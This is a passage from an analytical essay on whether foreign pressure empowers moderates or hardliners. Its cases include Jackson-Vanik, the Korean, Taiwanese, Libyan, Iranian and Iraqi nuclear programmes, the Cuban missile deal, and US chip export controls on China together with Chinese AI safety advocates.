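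In August 1972 Moscow imposed a "diploma tax" on emigrants with higher education, which fell heavily on Jews who wanted to leave. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment that would deny normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Nixon and Kissinger opposed it and preferred quiet diplomacy. Kissinger later argued that the Kremlin would see any public foreign demand about its domestic practices as an attack on its authority, and so would never give in to a law passed by Congress.

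The table uses American government figures from the Reagan Library's *USSR* file on Jewish emigration. Ethnic Germans, many of whom wanted to move to West Germany, are a comparison group.

| Year | Jews with visas for Israel | Ethnic Germans |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | 438 |
| 1971 | 14,300 | 446 |
| 1972 | 31,300 | 3,313 |
| 1973 | 34,800 | 4,436 |
| 1974 | 20,200 | 6,345 |
| 1975 | 13,209 | 5,752 |

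The dates don't quite fit the view that quiet diplomacy was succeeding until the amendment, which became law in January 1975, ruined it. Monthly departures fell from 4,300 in October 1973 to 1,600 in February 1974, almost a year before the law took effect. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 had made Israel a less attractive destination, and Soviet officials harassed applicants. People in Israel still sent 34,145 new invitations to Soviet Jews in 1975, so demand had not disappeared.

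Pressure in the peak years wasn't purely private either, since Jackson had proposed his measure by October 1972. Korey's *Jackson-Vanik*, a history by a participant on the amendment's side, credits it with an early concession. In March 1973, days after the Treasury secretary had raised emigration with Brezhnev in Moscow, 44 educated Jews left without paying the tax. A journalist with KGB connections then wrote in an Israeli newspaper that Moscow would no longer enforce it. According to The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration*, Brezhnev had called a closed Politburo session on 20 March in response to the proposed amendment. The Soviet leaders yielded to a public threat as quietly as they could.

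Soviet leaders were less accommodating when an American claimed a victory. In a letter of 18 October 1974, quoted by the Jewish Virtual Library, Kissinger told Jackson he had Soviet assurances that emigration would rise promptly from its 1973 level. Jackson publicised the letter and spoke of 60,000 emigrants a year. Gromyko objected privately within days, and Moscow published his objection in December. In January 1975 it rejected the trade agreement. Western boasting damaged the 2009 Iranian fuel deal in much the same way.

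Moscow also had a financial reason to walk away. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion in American credits, but a separate amendment by Senator Adlai Stevenson III capped the credits at $300 million over four years. The Soviets then had little to gain from making concessions.

The German figures are the best evidence for the quiet approach. West Germany negotiated without ultimatums, and German emigration rose in 1974 while Jewish emigration fell by 42 per cent. In 1975 German emigration fell by 9 per cent and Jewish emigration by 35 per cent. However, Bonn had recently accepted the post-war borders and was offering trade, so Moscow was getting more from it. Far fewer Germans than Jews were leaving, and Arab governments had no reason to object to Germans leaving.

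Later figures undermine Kissinger's prediction. With the amendment in force, Jewish emigration reached 51,320 in 1979, then fell to 896 in 1984, according to JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*. JTA links the swings to the general state of relations, which had collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan. The law did not prevent Soviet concessions or reliably produce them, and the totals do not show which Soviet officials it helped.

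### Private threats to South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops. Park arranged to buy a French plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American diplomats told his government privately that the purchase endangered American loans for a power reactor and the wider partnership between the two countries. Park gave up the plant in early 1976. That May, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review its entire relationship with South Korea if it pursued nuclear weapons. The CIA later reported that Park had suspended the weapons programme in December 1976.

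The warnings gave officials responsible for electricity and foreign loans a strong argument against the weapons scientists. It is hard to tell whether those officials gained influence, because Park decided such matters with a few trusted aides. The weapons scientists didn't gain from a public backlash, since most South Koreans hadn't heard about the threats.

Taiwan's case lasted longer. A nuclear research institute with links to the military was working towards producing plutonium. In September 1976, under American pressure, Taiwan promised not to extract plutonium. The following year the United States threatened to end nuclear cooperation, on which Taiwan's power reactors depended, and obtained tighter limits. Chiang Ching-kuo, who became president in 1978, complained to the American ambassador that few other countries would put up with such treatment. He complied, but the institute survived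 and resumed sensitive work in the 1980s; private pressure had stopped certain activities without weakening the people who wanted them.

In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, who had been spying for the CIA, fled to the United States. Chiang died the same month. American envoys privately demanded that his successor, Lee Teng-hui, close the institute's largest reactor, and he agreed within weeks. Lee was a civilian with little support in the army. The chief of the general staff, Hau Pei-tsun, had overseen the programme and resented the demand, but he did not stop the closure. Lee made him defence minister in 1989 and premier in 1990. Judging the demand's effect only by these appointments would suggest that it had strengthened the hardliner, even though Lee had agreed to close the reactor.

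Secrecy suited both cases unusually well because neither government had admitted to a weapons programme, so neither had to renounce one. Iran's leaders have called enrichment a national right for two decades, so they can't give it up as discreetly.

The lesson is also limited because South Korea and Taiwan relied on American arms, finance and protection. The United States threatened to withdraw this help, which a rival usually can't do, and giving in preserved support that both governments badly wanted. Even so, the threats were risky. Park had begun his nuclear programme because he doubted American protection, and threatening to reduce it could have strengthened the case for a bomb.

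### A hidden concession over Cuba

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States kept a concession secret. President Kennedy had publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. On the evening of 27 October his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, but that the president could not say so in public. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer the next day. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba, and President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island.

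Robert Kennedy then returned a Soviet letter that put the Turkish arrangement in writing. The Jupiter missiles were gone by April 1963. The Kennedys kept the bargain from most of their own advisers and from Turkey, and a former aide, Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that he had edited the explicit deal out of Robert's memoir.

The secrecy protected Kennedy from his own hardliners and from allies who might have felt betrayed. It left Khrushchev exposed, because he could not reveal the concession he had won. Most of the world thought he had simply backed down, and his colleagues held Cuba against him, among many other things, when they removed him in 1964. A Soviet diplomat told an American negotiator that Moscow would never let itself be caught like that again. But Katagiri and Min think Khrushchev's loss of face helped make the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests possible, because he could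 no longer press his demands over Berlin.

The secret offer may not have persuaded Khrushchev to withdraw. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that he had decided to do so before Dobrynin's report of the offer reached him.

### Where private threats fail

Private threats can leak. *The New York Times* reported the closure of Taiwan's reactor in March 1988, within about two months. In the example above, with s at 4, a one-in-four chance of exposure adds 1 to the expected loss from yielding in private. The harm needed to make the target give in then rises from 8 to 10, which is more than the public threat needs. A threat that might come out also puts its maker's reputation at risk, which partly offsets this increase. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) includes this reputational effect in a formal model of back channels. Exposure can also ruin an agreement already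 reached. A Tufts University report on a discussion of secret diplomacy warns that people who feel blindsided by a deal may refuse to ratify it.

A private threat is also easy to deny, and so is the promise that goes with it. A minister who gives something up in return for an unwritten promise of relief has nothing to show his colleagues if the relief doesn't arrive. Written terms would help him but would make a leak more damaging.

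A public threat can reassure allies as well as warn an opponent. When Kennedy spoke about Berlin on television in July 1961, both Khrushchev and West Germans could hear the commitment, whereas a private letter to Moscow would not have reassured West Germans.

The target may also not believe a private threat. Early on 3 October 1950, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. India passed on the warning, but many officials in Washington distrusted Panikkar, and Truman suspected an attempt to influence a coming vote at the United Nations. American troops crossed the line within days, and Chinese forces attacked before the end of the month.

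## Nuclear programmes that stopped or grew under pressure

South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear work under private threats from their protector, the United States. Libya gave up a weapons programme under pressure from governments it had fought for decades, so it is the strongest case for the view that an enemy's coercion can help moderates.

### How Libya's reformers won the argument

Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969, began seeking nuclear weapons within a year and sponsored terrorist attacks abroad. The United States first tried open force. In April 1986 it bombed Libya, including Gaddafi's family compound, in retaliation for an attack on a Berlin nightclub. The political scientists Jentleson and Whytock conclude in *Who “Won” Libya?* that the raid failed. American planners hoped it would provoke a coup, but it strengthened Gaddafi against rivals in his own government. In December 1988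 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and Washington and London held Libya responsible.

In 1992 the UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya because Gaddafi would not hand over two Lockerbie suspects. The next year it also banned sales of oil equipment. Sanctions, low oil prices and mismanagement badly damaged the economy, and output fell 30 per cent in 1993. In the mid-1990s the regime's leaders split between pragmatists, who wanted economic reform and foreign investment, and hardliners, who wanted to keep defying the West. Gaddafi stayed silent for a time, but in 1998 he sided with the pragmatists and said that free markets and investment were now "the fashion".

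The pragmatists' victory did not change the nuclear programme for another five years. In July 1995, while the sanctions were in force, Libya had decided to revive its nuclear work. It bought centrifuges from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology. In 2000 it received two advanced centrifuges and ordered 10,000 more, and Khan later supplied a bomb design.

Secret talks between American, British and Libyan officials had begun in May 1999, a month after Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects. Musa Kusa, an intelligence chief close to Gaddafi, led the Libyans. Martin Indyk, who led the Americans, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. The Americans put Lockerbie first, partly because the victims' families insisted on it, and suspended the talks in 2000 for fear of a leak during the presidential campaign. The talks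 resumed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Gaddafi that a weapons deal would bring normal relations. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, then a student in London, provided a second channel.

By March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, British officials thought the Libyans were ready to negotiate seriously. In early October the Americans and their allies stopped the BBC China, a German-owned ship, at the Italian port of Taranto and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Soon afterwards Libya let American and British experts into its weapons sites. On 19 December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and accept inspections.

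The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she identifies the defenders of Libya's nuclear programme as radicals who wanted weapons to support revolution abroad, groups in the army, and officials who allegedly profited from the black-market purchases. Libya's negotiators reportedly asked for secrecy in the last stage because they feared such opposition.

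### Fear, money and assurances

Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to disarm, noting that Libya came forward five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. The talks were already well advanced by then, so the capture explains little. Libya's former foreign minister, Abd al-Rahman Shalgam, gave better evidence that fear played a part. Cigar (2012), in *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament*, reports his claim that President Bush sent Gaddafi a private message in 2001, through Algeria's president, threatening to destroy Libya's weapons and everything else unless he gave them up. Shalgam broke with Gaddafi in 2011 and may have wanted to portray him as frightened. But his claim has some support, because a government that had firmly decided in 1999 to give up its programme would not have ordered 10,000 centrifuges in 2000. Something must have changed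 its mind later.

Libya's oil income roughly doubled between 1998 and the early 2000s, which is a difficulty for the economic explanation too. Jentleson and Whytock answer that the reformers were thinking about lost opportunities. American firms had built much of Libya's oil industry, and American sanctions blocked the supply of spare parts. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had searched junkyards for parts to recondition. A participant in the later diplomacy recalled in Al Majalla that Libya was obviously desperate to dismantle the programme.

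Jentleson and Whytock argue that force was one factor in Libya's decision to give up its nuclear programme, but probably not the most important. In their account, the pressure worked because it was credible, because each Libyan concession brought a benefit, and because Washington limited its demands to Libya's policies. They call domestic elites "circuit breakers" when they block foreign pressure and "transmission belts" when they carry it to the leader. Gaddafi's revolutionary committees blocked it in the 1980s, but by 2003 the officials who wanted trade and investment were carrying it to him.

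Libya asked repeatedly for assurances that its concessions would not lead to an attempt to overthrow Gaddafi. Before the Lockerbie trial, UN secretary-general Kofi Annan had to pass on a promise that nobody would use the proceedings to undermine the regime. Hardliners in Washington made such promises harder to give. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, reportedly wanted to add democracy and human rights to the agenda. John Bolton, an under-secretary of state who favoured regime change, sought a bigger role until the British persuaded the White House to keep him off the negotiating team.

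An invented example shows why these promises could matter more than sanctions relief. Suppose a ruler values relief at 10 and staying in power at 100. If he thinks disarming raises his risk of overthrow by 5 percentage points, he expects to lose 5 and accepts the deal. If he thinks it raises the risk by 15 points, he expects to lose 15 and refuses, even though the sanctions and threats are the same.

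Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said his father feared that without the nuclear programme, the West might one day support a popular uprising against him. Libya sought a security guarantee but, according to Braut-Hegghammer, did not get one. Yet Saif told a newspaper at the time that the United States had "committed itself to defend us". Either he was promoting the deal to Arab readers or the two sides had understood the talks differently.

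Libya also gave up less by disarming than it seemed to. Braut-Hegghammer describes the programme as a series of projects that collapsed. Senior Libyans told her that they had been five years from a weapon, which she considers unrealistic. A government with a working programme might have asked for much more in return.

The reformers' gains did not last. Shukri Ghanem, an economist who became prime minister in 2003, lost the post in 2006 after resistance to his reforms. By then many of the officials Braut-Hegghammer interviewed felt cheated. The deal had brought less investment than they had hoped, and they resented the suggestion that they had disarmed out of fear of sharing Saddam's fate.

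### Gaddafi's fall and what others made of it

*One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) called Libya a model for ending a weapons programme by changing a regime's behaviour instead of the regime. In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. On 17 March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and two days later an American-led coalition began bombing his forces. Musa Kusa fled to Britain that month. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

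NATO said it was protecting civilians in Libya, but the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that it mainly aimed to overthrow Gaddafi. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told Russian television that Libya's experience was a lesson to everyone never to trust the West.

Khamenei said in March 2011 that Gaddafi had traded his nuclear equipment for incentives like sweets given to a child, while Iran had expanded its facilities "year after year", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Khamenei*. North Korea's foreign ministry said the bombing of Libya taught "a serious lesson" about the need for strong defences, as Deccan Herald reported. The State Department replied that the attack had "absolutely no connection" with Libya's disarmament, according to Hwang (2011), in *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*. The coalition may have had other motives, but that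 doesn't answer North Korea's point that a nuclear-armed Libya would have been safer.

Both governments had reached their conclusions long before. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, and Khamenei was praising a policy Iran had followed for years. Cigar found similar opinions in Ukraine, Belarus, Pakistan and the Gulf, but mostly in newspapers, and the president of Belarus had called his country's disarmament a major error a year before the war. These cases are therefore weak evidence that Libya's fate changed any government's policy, though it did give opponents of disarmament an example that moderates would find hard to rebut.

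American officials made Libya's example more alarming to North Korea. In May 2018, weeks before Donald Trump was due to meet Kim Jong Un, Vice President Mike Pence warned that North Korea could end like Gaddafi's Libya if it did not make a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning*. In a statement published by North Korea Leadership Watch, Choe Son Hui, a North Korean vice foreign minister, replied that her country had "paid a heavy price" to avoid that fate. Trump cancelled the summit and then restored it.

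### Iran in 2003 and 2013

Iran made a concession two months before Libya did. In 2002 an exile group had revealed secret nuclear sites, and in September 2003 the IAEA's board gave Tehran until the end of October to account for its nuclear work. By then, American troops were in Afghanistan and Iraq, on both sides of Iran. On 21 October 2003 the British, French and German foreign ministers flew to Tehran, where Hassan Rouhani, then secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, agreed to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. The Europeans recognised Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and raised the prospect of access to technology. They also wanted to keep the dispute at the IAEA and away from the Security Council, which could impose sanctions.

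American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in autumn 2003, mainly because of international pressure. But the reformist president, Mohammad Khatami, already wanted better relations with Europe, so his government was inclined to bargain. Iran's suspension of uranium enrichment was also partly tactical, since Hassan Rouhani, its chief nuclear negotiator at the time, later said that Iran had kept installing equipment at Isfahan during the talks.

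Iran most wanted American security guarantees, which the Europeans could not give. Jentleson and Whytock report that Iranian negotiators kept asking for them, while Washington had placed Iran in an "axis of evil". In August 2005 the Europeans asked Iran to give up enrichment for the long term. Iran refused and restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment. Jentleson and Whytock treat the restart as one of President Ahmadinejad's first major decisions, but Khatami's outgoing government had notified the IAEA of it days before Ahmadinejad took office. The moderates had therefore given up on the bargain before they lost power. In 2007 the authorities arrested Hossein Mousavian, one of Rouhani's negotiators, on suspicion of spying.

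Rouhani was elected in June 2013, after pressure on Iran had become much heavier. New American and European sanctions had cut its oil exports by roughly half. In February 2012 Khamenei vowed not to retreat, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's top ayatollah*. According to The Iran Primer's *Khamenei*, he said early in 2013 that Iran could not negotiate "under pressures and threats" and that Iranians who favoured direct talks were simple-minded or had ulterior motives. On 21 March he said he was not opposed to direct talks but was "not optimistic", and he insisted on Iran's right to enrich, according to The Iran Primer.

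Rouhani used the sanctions as a campaign argument, and so did some conservatives. In a televised debate Ali Akbar Velayati, Khamenei's foreign policy adviser, attacked the nuclear negotiator Saeed Jalili for making no progress while the sanctions continued. Rouhani won about 51 per cent of the vote and Jalili about 11. It also helped Rouhani that the only reformist candidate withdrew in his favour, several conservatives split their side's vote, and many Iranians blamed Ahmadinejad for the state of the economy.

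American officials had also met Iranians secretly in Oman in March 2013, before the election, and indicated that Washington might accept limited enrichment. William Burns, who led the American team, had also negotiated with Musa Kusa. Khamenei had allowed the contact while Ahmadinejad was still president, so the election did not start the talks, though they moved much faster afterwards. Iran signed an interim agreement in November 2013 and the JCPOA in 2015.

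### Iraq after the strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Like the killing of Fakhrizadeh in Iran, the attack came with no demand.

Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that in September, after the attack on Osiraq, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Saddam had imprisoned Jafar on suspicion of helping the opposition. Reiter says the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute gives a smaller, tenfold increase in both staff and money, so the exact scale is uncertain. Iraq's war with Iran may also have caused some of the growth.

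Jafar advised Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while the new work went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings.

Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about whether Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme before the attack on Osirak. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, whom others in the programme accused of lying or exaggerating. Braut-Hegghammer used newer Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that the strike, which was meant to stop Iraq from building a bomb, triggered a covert weapons programme that had not previously existed.

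The raid did not change which faction governed. Saddam made the decisions both before and after it, and it seems to have hardened his own view.

Defenders of the strike reply that it delayed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, argued that it kept Saddam from having a bomb during the 1991 Gulf War. Jeremy Tamsett argued that it forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which proved much harder. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was slower.

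How much time Israel gained depends on how much plutonium Osirak could have produced. A sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. The Iraqis expected the reactor to produce about 2 kilograms a year, the French 4 and the Israelis 8, so one bomb's worth would have taken between about eight months and two and a half years. Reiter thinks Iraq would never have got that far, because it would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times in front of French technicians, and France could have cut off the fuel supply. He also argues that Iraq would have had no weapon by 1991 even with enough plutonium, because it had not solved other problems of bomb design by then.

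By 1990 Jafar expected enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraq fell short because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and had to admit inspectors with far greater powers. Nobody planning the 1981 raid could have counted on that. The strike may well have delayed an Iraqi bomb, but it left a larger programme that foreign governments could no longer see.

### Which conditions recur

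| Case | Demand | Assurance | Publicity | Moderates beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 1986 | End terrorism; Washington also wanted Gaddafi gone | None | Open bombing | Weak | Terrorism and weapons work continued |
| Libya, 1999–2003 | Settle Lockerbie and disarm | Repeated promises not to seek regime change | Mostly secret talks | Had won the economic argument | Gave up its programmes |
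| Iran, 2003 | Suspend enrichment and accept inspections | From Europe but not Washington | Public deadline, private bargaining | Held the presidency | Suspended enrichment for about two years |
| Iran, 2013 | Limit enrichment | Some enrichment could continue | Public sanctions, secret talks | Out of office, then won the election | Interim deal, then the JCPOA |
| Iraq, 1981 | None | None | Open attack | No visible faction | Larger, secret programme |

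In all three cases that ended in concessions, the rivals made demands the regime could meet and still survive, offered something in return and did part of the bargaining in private. South Korea and Taiwan fit the same pattern. The strength of the moderates varied more. Iran's, for example, had been out of the presidency for eight years before Rouhani won. But in each case some officials already wanted a deal for their own reasons.

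None of the three bargains held for long. The Europeans could not deliver American guarantees in 2005, the coalition bombed Gaddafi's forces in 2011, and the United States left the JCPOA in 2018. Reformers in another country would now have to persuade their colleagues that the next assurance would be more reliable.

These cases can't show which condition mattered most, because the conditions mostly appeared together or not at all. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and five episodes in three countries cover only a few of them. The episodes are not independent either. Rouhani negotiated for Iran in 2003 and returned ten years later, having learned from that failure. More cases of bombing would help, but Fuhrmann, who surveyed attacks on nuclear facilities, calls such attacks relatively rare.

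## China's response to US chip controls

No government has admitted sabotaging a rival's AI programme, so the nearest observed case is the American effort to keep advanced chips, such as Nvidia's, out of China. Developers need thousands of these chips to train a large AI model. The export controls are closer to a sanction than to sabotage, because they withhold a supply, whereas sabotage would wreck machines that China already owns and might kill people. A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may also rent one abroad, smuggle it in or use a worse one made at home.

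The US chip controls came mostly without a demand. Washington didn't offer to lift them if Beijing limited its AI development, so no Chinese official had to argue for giving in. The controls can still show whether years of public pressure on a technology strengthen the people who want to race to develop it and weaken those who want limits.

### From ZTE to the H200

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years. ZTE had illegally sold American technology to Iran and North Korea and then misled officials about punishing the staff responsible. It relied on American chips, so it stopped most of its business within weeks. Trump intervened, and the department lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and put $400 million in escrow.

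In May 2019 the department put Huawei, a much larger company, on its Entity List. American firms need a licence to send certain technologies to anyone on the list. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made with American equipment, which cut Huawei off from its main Taiwanese supplier. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, count 3 Chinese firms on the list in 1997 and 345 in 2022.

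The October 2022 rules applied to all of China, barring sales of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H800, which Washington also banned in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 to train its best-known models.

Beijing answered some of these measures with its own. The December 2024 figures come from Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New U.S. Export Curbs* (2024), and the last two rows come from *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analysis by the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

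| American step | Chinese countermeasure |
|---|---|
| October 2022: controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | 2023: ban on the American firm Micron's chips in critical infrastructure; export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics |
| December 2024: 136 more Chinese firms listed, and limits on fast memory chips | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, announced the next day |
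| September 2025: rules extended to subsidiaries of listed firms | October 2025: sweeping controls on rare earths; both sides then shelved their measures |
| November 2026: licences for advanced chips sent to data centres in five countries | Threat of countermeasures |

Trump's second administration repeatedly reversed its policy on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. It allowed them again in July and soon asked for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25 per cent share.

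By then Beijing was itself discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials urged companies to avoid the chip. The *Financial Times* reported that this was partly a reaction to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had said that Washington wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting. If the report is right, Lutnick's remark helped undermine a US concession.

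In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who saw this as temporary relief for companies training AI models and thought China still aimed for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries came in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

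According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips. That describes the government better than Chinese internet companies, which clearly wanted the chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites people familiar with the matter who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. One of them said that a server with eight of the chips cost over 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier.

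### Self-reliance before 2018

Techno-nationalism is the belief that a country's security and standing depend on its own technology, and that the state should therefore build up domestic industries and rely less on foreigners. The American economist Robert Reich popularised the term in 1987 while writing about the United States and Japan.

China's push for technological self-reliance is much older than the chip controls. A national science plan issued in 2006 promoted "indigenous innovation" and aimed to cut the country's reliance on foreign technology to 30 per cent or less by 2020. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set targets for domestic producers to supply 40 per cent of core components and key materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. In April 2016, two years before the ZTE ban, Xi Jinping called dependence on others for core internet technology China's greatest hidden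 danger.

State funding also began before the US controls. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion). A second fund followed in October 2019, five months after the Huawei listing, with 204 billion yuan ($29 billion), 47 per cent more than the first. The third, in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), 69 per cent more than the second. Local governments and state banks spent a great deal more.

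The party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other fields. The national legislature approved the plan in March 2026.

These policies began before 2018, so the US controls imposed from that year on could not have created them. Earlier American pressure may still have influenced them. The United States had restricted sales of military-related technology to China for decades, and *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how American security reviews caused a Chinese bid for the chipmaker Fairchild to fail in 2015.

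### What the controls changed

Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to the papers that used them. Chinese papers accounted for 1 per cent of the matches in 2000 and 26 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent. The Chinese share passed the American one in 2021, before the first US chip controls covering all of China. Part of the rise may reflect growth in the number of Chinese papers. That growth less easily explains why, among ideas less than ten years old, the share that first appeared in Chinese papers rose from 7 to 46 per cent.

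The long trend doesn't rule out an effect from the controls, and the best evidence that such controls can have one comes from an earlier rule. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of 59 types of product with military uses, after dropping 18 others from its draft list. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the restricted products. However, officials did not choose the dropped products at random, and China's 2006 science plan may have favoured the fields that Washington considered sensitive.

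Cao and colleagues found the opposite for companies on the Entity List, which later filed fewer and lower-quality patents. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. Both results can be true, because a firm can try to replace a component it has lost, but losing research partners also means losing their knowledge. Both studies found gains further up the supply chain, though the gain Cao and colleagues found was modest. A third study, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that listed manufacturers' research intensity rose by about 17 per cent the following year, partly because of government subsidies. Research spending can also rise while patents fall if the new work is slow or duplicates what foreigners already sell.

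Patents are a poor guide to whether China can make the chips it needs. When Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023, Beijing treated it as proof that China was overcoming the controls, while American officials treated it as proof that the controls were working, according to CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*. Both views have some support, since the chip was better than many had expected but still years behind the best.

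The controls may also have changed how Chinese developers work. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied how often developers copied public projects related to language models to work on them. Around four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project among developers in China's time zones and by 0.012 among those in America's. They present this as an association. China's National Day holiday fell in the week before the October 2022 rules, so some of the increase may be people returning to work.

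*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares chipmaking equipment with the equipment used to make solar cells. The United States never restricted exports of solar equipment, yet China now dominates that industry. Beijing would probably have pursued its own chip equipment even without controls.

The controls changed companies' incentives. Chinese firms had long preferred foreign chips because they were better, which left domestic chipmakers short of customers. Suppose a company would save 30 by building a data centre with Nvidia chips but lose 100 if Washington later cut off supplies and support. If it puts the risk of a cutoff at 20 per cent, it expects to gain 10 by choosing Nvidia. At 40 per cent it expects to lose 10, so it buys Chinese chips even though Nvidia's are still available. Each reversal in American policy makes the higher estimate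 more reasonable, including the reversals that reopened sales.

### Who gained

There is much less evidence about individual officials than about patents. Domestic chipmakers and their suppliers gained customers and state money. Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, but it recovered to 862 billion in 2024, and the company became central to the government's plans for AI chips. The ministries that approve imports gained power over Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which would rather buy from Nvidia.

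The party also took more direct control of science and technology policy, creating a Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023 to oversee the ministries. Xi was centralising power in many fields, so the chip controls don't fully explain this change.

In July 2022 Ding Wenwu, who ran the chip fund, and several of his colleagues came under investigation. Waste and corruption on that scale might have led the government to cut back, but it raised far more money for the third fund, at a time when foreign suppliers looked less reliable than ever. That increase is the clearest sign that the controls gave techno-nationalists political cover. On the whole, the controls sped up an existing policy and made it easier to defend.

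### Chinese advocates of AI safety

If pressure discredits moderates, China's advocates of AI safety should have lost ground as the controls tightened. Before the October 2022 controls, they mostly worked on general principles. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped draft the Beijing AI Principles in 2019, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired a government committee that published its own principles that year. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, joined talks on military uses of AI between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

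They became more prominent after the controls:

- In May 2023 Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, another Tsinghua scientist, signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.
- In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit, two weeks after Washington had tightened the chip rules.
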